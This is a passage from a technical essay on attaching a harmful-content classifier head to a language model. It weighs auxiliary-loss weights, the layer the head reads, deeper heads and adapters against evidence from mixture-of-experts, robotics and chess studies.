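The difference is small in both models, about 0.006 nats per token. Interference may not explain all of it, because the bias method also balanced the experts much better. Other versions of the bias rule gave perplexities of up to 9.54 in the smaller model, so the details of the method matter almost as much as removing the loss.

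A larger weight on the auxiliary loss does more harm, but a weight of zero is not always best. In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), a weight of 1 gave the worst language loss of those tried. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that without the auxiliary loss, some experts went unused and the training loss stopped improving early, while weights between 0.001 and 0.01 gave the lowest language loss. The auxiliary loss helps generation in these models because they need their experts to be in use, and a safety head has no obvious counterpart to that need.

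The other way to limit the total effect of the head's gradient is to delay it, as SafeKey does. In X Square Robot's experiment, starting the gradient late led to a result 7 points lower than allowing it throughout training. A delay should hurt a safety head less if the head can already get most of the information it needs from the unchanged backbone.

### The layer the head reads

A lower head moves fewer layers directly, but those layers must make the label readable sooner than they otherwise would.

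Suppose an early layer can pass on only one number, h = a cos θ + b sin θ. Later layers need feature a for generation, while feature b predicts the label. The two features are independent and have variance 1. With the best linear estimates, the squared error is sin²θ for a and cos²θ for b, so the joint loss is

sin²θ + λ cos²θ

If λ is below 1, the best choice is θ = 0, and the layer passes on *a* and drops *b*. If λ is above 1, the best choice is θ = 90°, and *a* is no longer available for generation. If the layer could pass on two numbers, it could keep both features without a trade-off.

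Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a model is more likely to run short of computation than of space. If a model normally takes 20 layers to work out whether a request is harmful, a head on layer 8 trains the first eight layers to do that work early, using weights that also prepare features for later layers. Each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so label information written at layer 8 remains until a later layer removes it.

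Early-exit networks have long had this problem. They attach classifiers to several layers so that the network can stop early on easy inputs and save computation. In image networks, an early classifier can lower the accuracy of the final one because it trains the first layers to separate the classes immediately instead of keeping details for later layers to combine. The conflict should be milder in early-exit language models, whose exits usually predict the next token, as the last layer does. A safety head on a middle layer has a different target from the last layer, so it is more like the image case.

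Attaching the head to a higher layer avoids this pressure, but its gradient then reaches more of the backbone. At the last layer, the gradient acts directly on the hidden state that the language-model head takes as input. The choice of layer may matter little for detection, since Ridder and colleagues' head did almost equally well on the middle and last layers.

### A deeper head

A linear head can succeed only if a single direction in the hidden state separates safe from unsafe text. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1, and text is unsafe when exactly one of them is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear head can do no better than give every text a score of 0.5. Its loss can fall further only if the backbone supplies a new feature. A two-layer head can compute whether the two features differ itself, so its error can go to zero without the backbone changing.

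The shape of the gradient changes too. If the head's lower layers compute g(h) and its last layer has weights w, then

∂L_cls/∂h = (p − t) J(h)ᵀ w

where J(h) is the matrix of derivatives of g at h. This direction can differ for every text, so the head no longer pushes all hidden states along one line.

Methods that train image models by comparing pictures put a few extra layers, called a projection head, between the backbone and the loss, and discard them after training. The features below the projection head usually transfer better to other tasks than its output does, because much of the specialisation to the training loss happens in the extra layers.

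An and colleagues' large head made accurate predictions even with its gradient blocked from the backbone, landing within a few pixels of the true contact points on new images. It reads several layers, taking fine visual detail from early ones and the meaning of the scene from later ones. A safety head could do the same, and would then depend less on the backbone to gather all the relevant information in one layer.

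Medusa's design suggests a way to avoid the erratic early gradients of a large, randomly initialized head. Developers can first fit a linear safety head on the frozen backbone, then add an inner layer that starts at zero and has a residual connection around it. The deeper head initially computes the same output as the linear one.

### Which weights may move

Medusa uses adapters and a lower learning rate to limit how much the backbone changes. The lower learning rate slows every change to the backbone, including those from the language loss, whereas a smaller λ weakens only the head's gradient.

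Developers can switch adapters off to recover the original backbone. Cai and colleagues did this during training to get the original model's predictions without storing a second model. A safety system could in principle generate text with the adapters off and classify it with them on. This would leave generation unchanged, but every text would need a second pass through the backbone, so the head would lose its main advantage of adding almost no computation.

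Robot developers often give the new output its own weights at every layer. Driess and colleagues' action module has 300 million weights, alongside a backbone of about 2 billion. The module attends to the backbone's tokens, but not vice versa. Like an ordinary safety head, it can therefore change the backbone's text only through training.

### When an auxiliary loss helps

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model Fine-Tuning with Structured Stage and Keyframe Supervision*, trained a head that closely resembles a safety head in form. It is a binary classifier that labels each moment as free movement or handling an object. Its cross-entropy loss updates the backbone, and the head does not run after training. A second head predicts the robot's joint positions when it next grips or releases something. Each loss has a weight of 0.01, and each head reads its own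 extra token.

The table gives average success on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No auxiliary heads | 47.8 |
| Stage classifier only | 54.3 |
| Keyframe predictor only | 53.3 |
| Both | 58.5 |
| Both, reading an existing token instead | 50.8 |

The difference between two rows has a standard error of about 3 points, so the ranking of the middle rows is uncertain. The main result is more certain. Using both heads together raised average success across ten tasks from 52.4% to 59.8%, and every task improved.

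The labels in this study and in An and colleagues' both describe what the robot is doing or should do next, yet letting the head's gradient reach the backbone helped in one and did great harm in the other, so a relevant label is not enough. Xu and colleagues' heads had a low weight and used their own tokens, which leaves the tokens that carry the image and instruction freer to keep their existing features. When a head read an existing token instead, the gain was smaller but there was no harm, so the separate tokens can't fully explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' backbone had also already learned to control robots, whereas An and colleagues' had to learn that during the same run. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

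In some designs, the benefit depends on the main task using the auxiliary features. *V-Link* (2026) adds tokens that learn about depth and object identity. The spatial tokens raised a robot's success rate from 38.0% to 51.2%. With the auxiliary losses in place but the tokens hidden from the action module, success was only 39.8%, so the losses' effect on the backbone contributed little by itself. In *PAIR* (2026), an alignment loss shapes features that the action module uses, and raising the loss's weight from 0 to 0.01 and then 0.1 increased success from 97.2% to 97.8% and then 98.4%.

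Extra token-prediction heads might help generation too. Some developers use multi-token prediction as an auxiliary loss during pretraining, on the theory that a hidden state that helps predict later words must carry information about the text to come. Medusa adds its heads only after pretraining, and training them jointly with the model left answer quality unchanged.

The clearest language-model evidence on which labels help comes from chess. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, trained models to choose the best move and to do extra tasks, which had a weight of 1 and were answered as text through the same language-model head. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 100,000 best-move examples found the best move in 20.6% of positions drawn as text diagrams. Adding 200,000 examples about legal moves and the positions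 they lead to raised this to 22.6%. Adding 200,000 more best-move examples instead had about the same effect (22.2%).

Extra questions about static facts, such as how many pieces were on the board, gave smaller and less consistent gains. A safety label is more like these questions, because it describes a text without indicating how it should continue.

Even the helpful tasks made one model less accurate on an unfamiliar format. Kim and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on positions in a compact notation. The extra tasks raised its accuracy in that notation from 17.2% to 18.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the same kind of position drawn as a diagram from 15.2% to 7.7%. The two Qwen models showed no such drop. Feature distortion would produce this pattern of gain on familiar inputs and loss on unfamiliar ones, but the study did not measure hidden states.

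A safety label is most likely to help generation when the right continuation depends on it, as it did in SafeKey's training data. In most ordinary text, the next word depends little on whether the text is harmful, so the head's gradient can do little to improve generation there. The language loss on that text then has to prevent any damage from the gradient.
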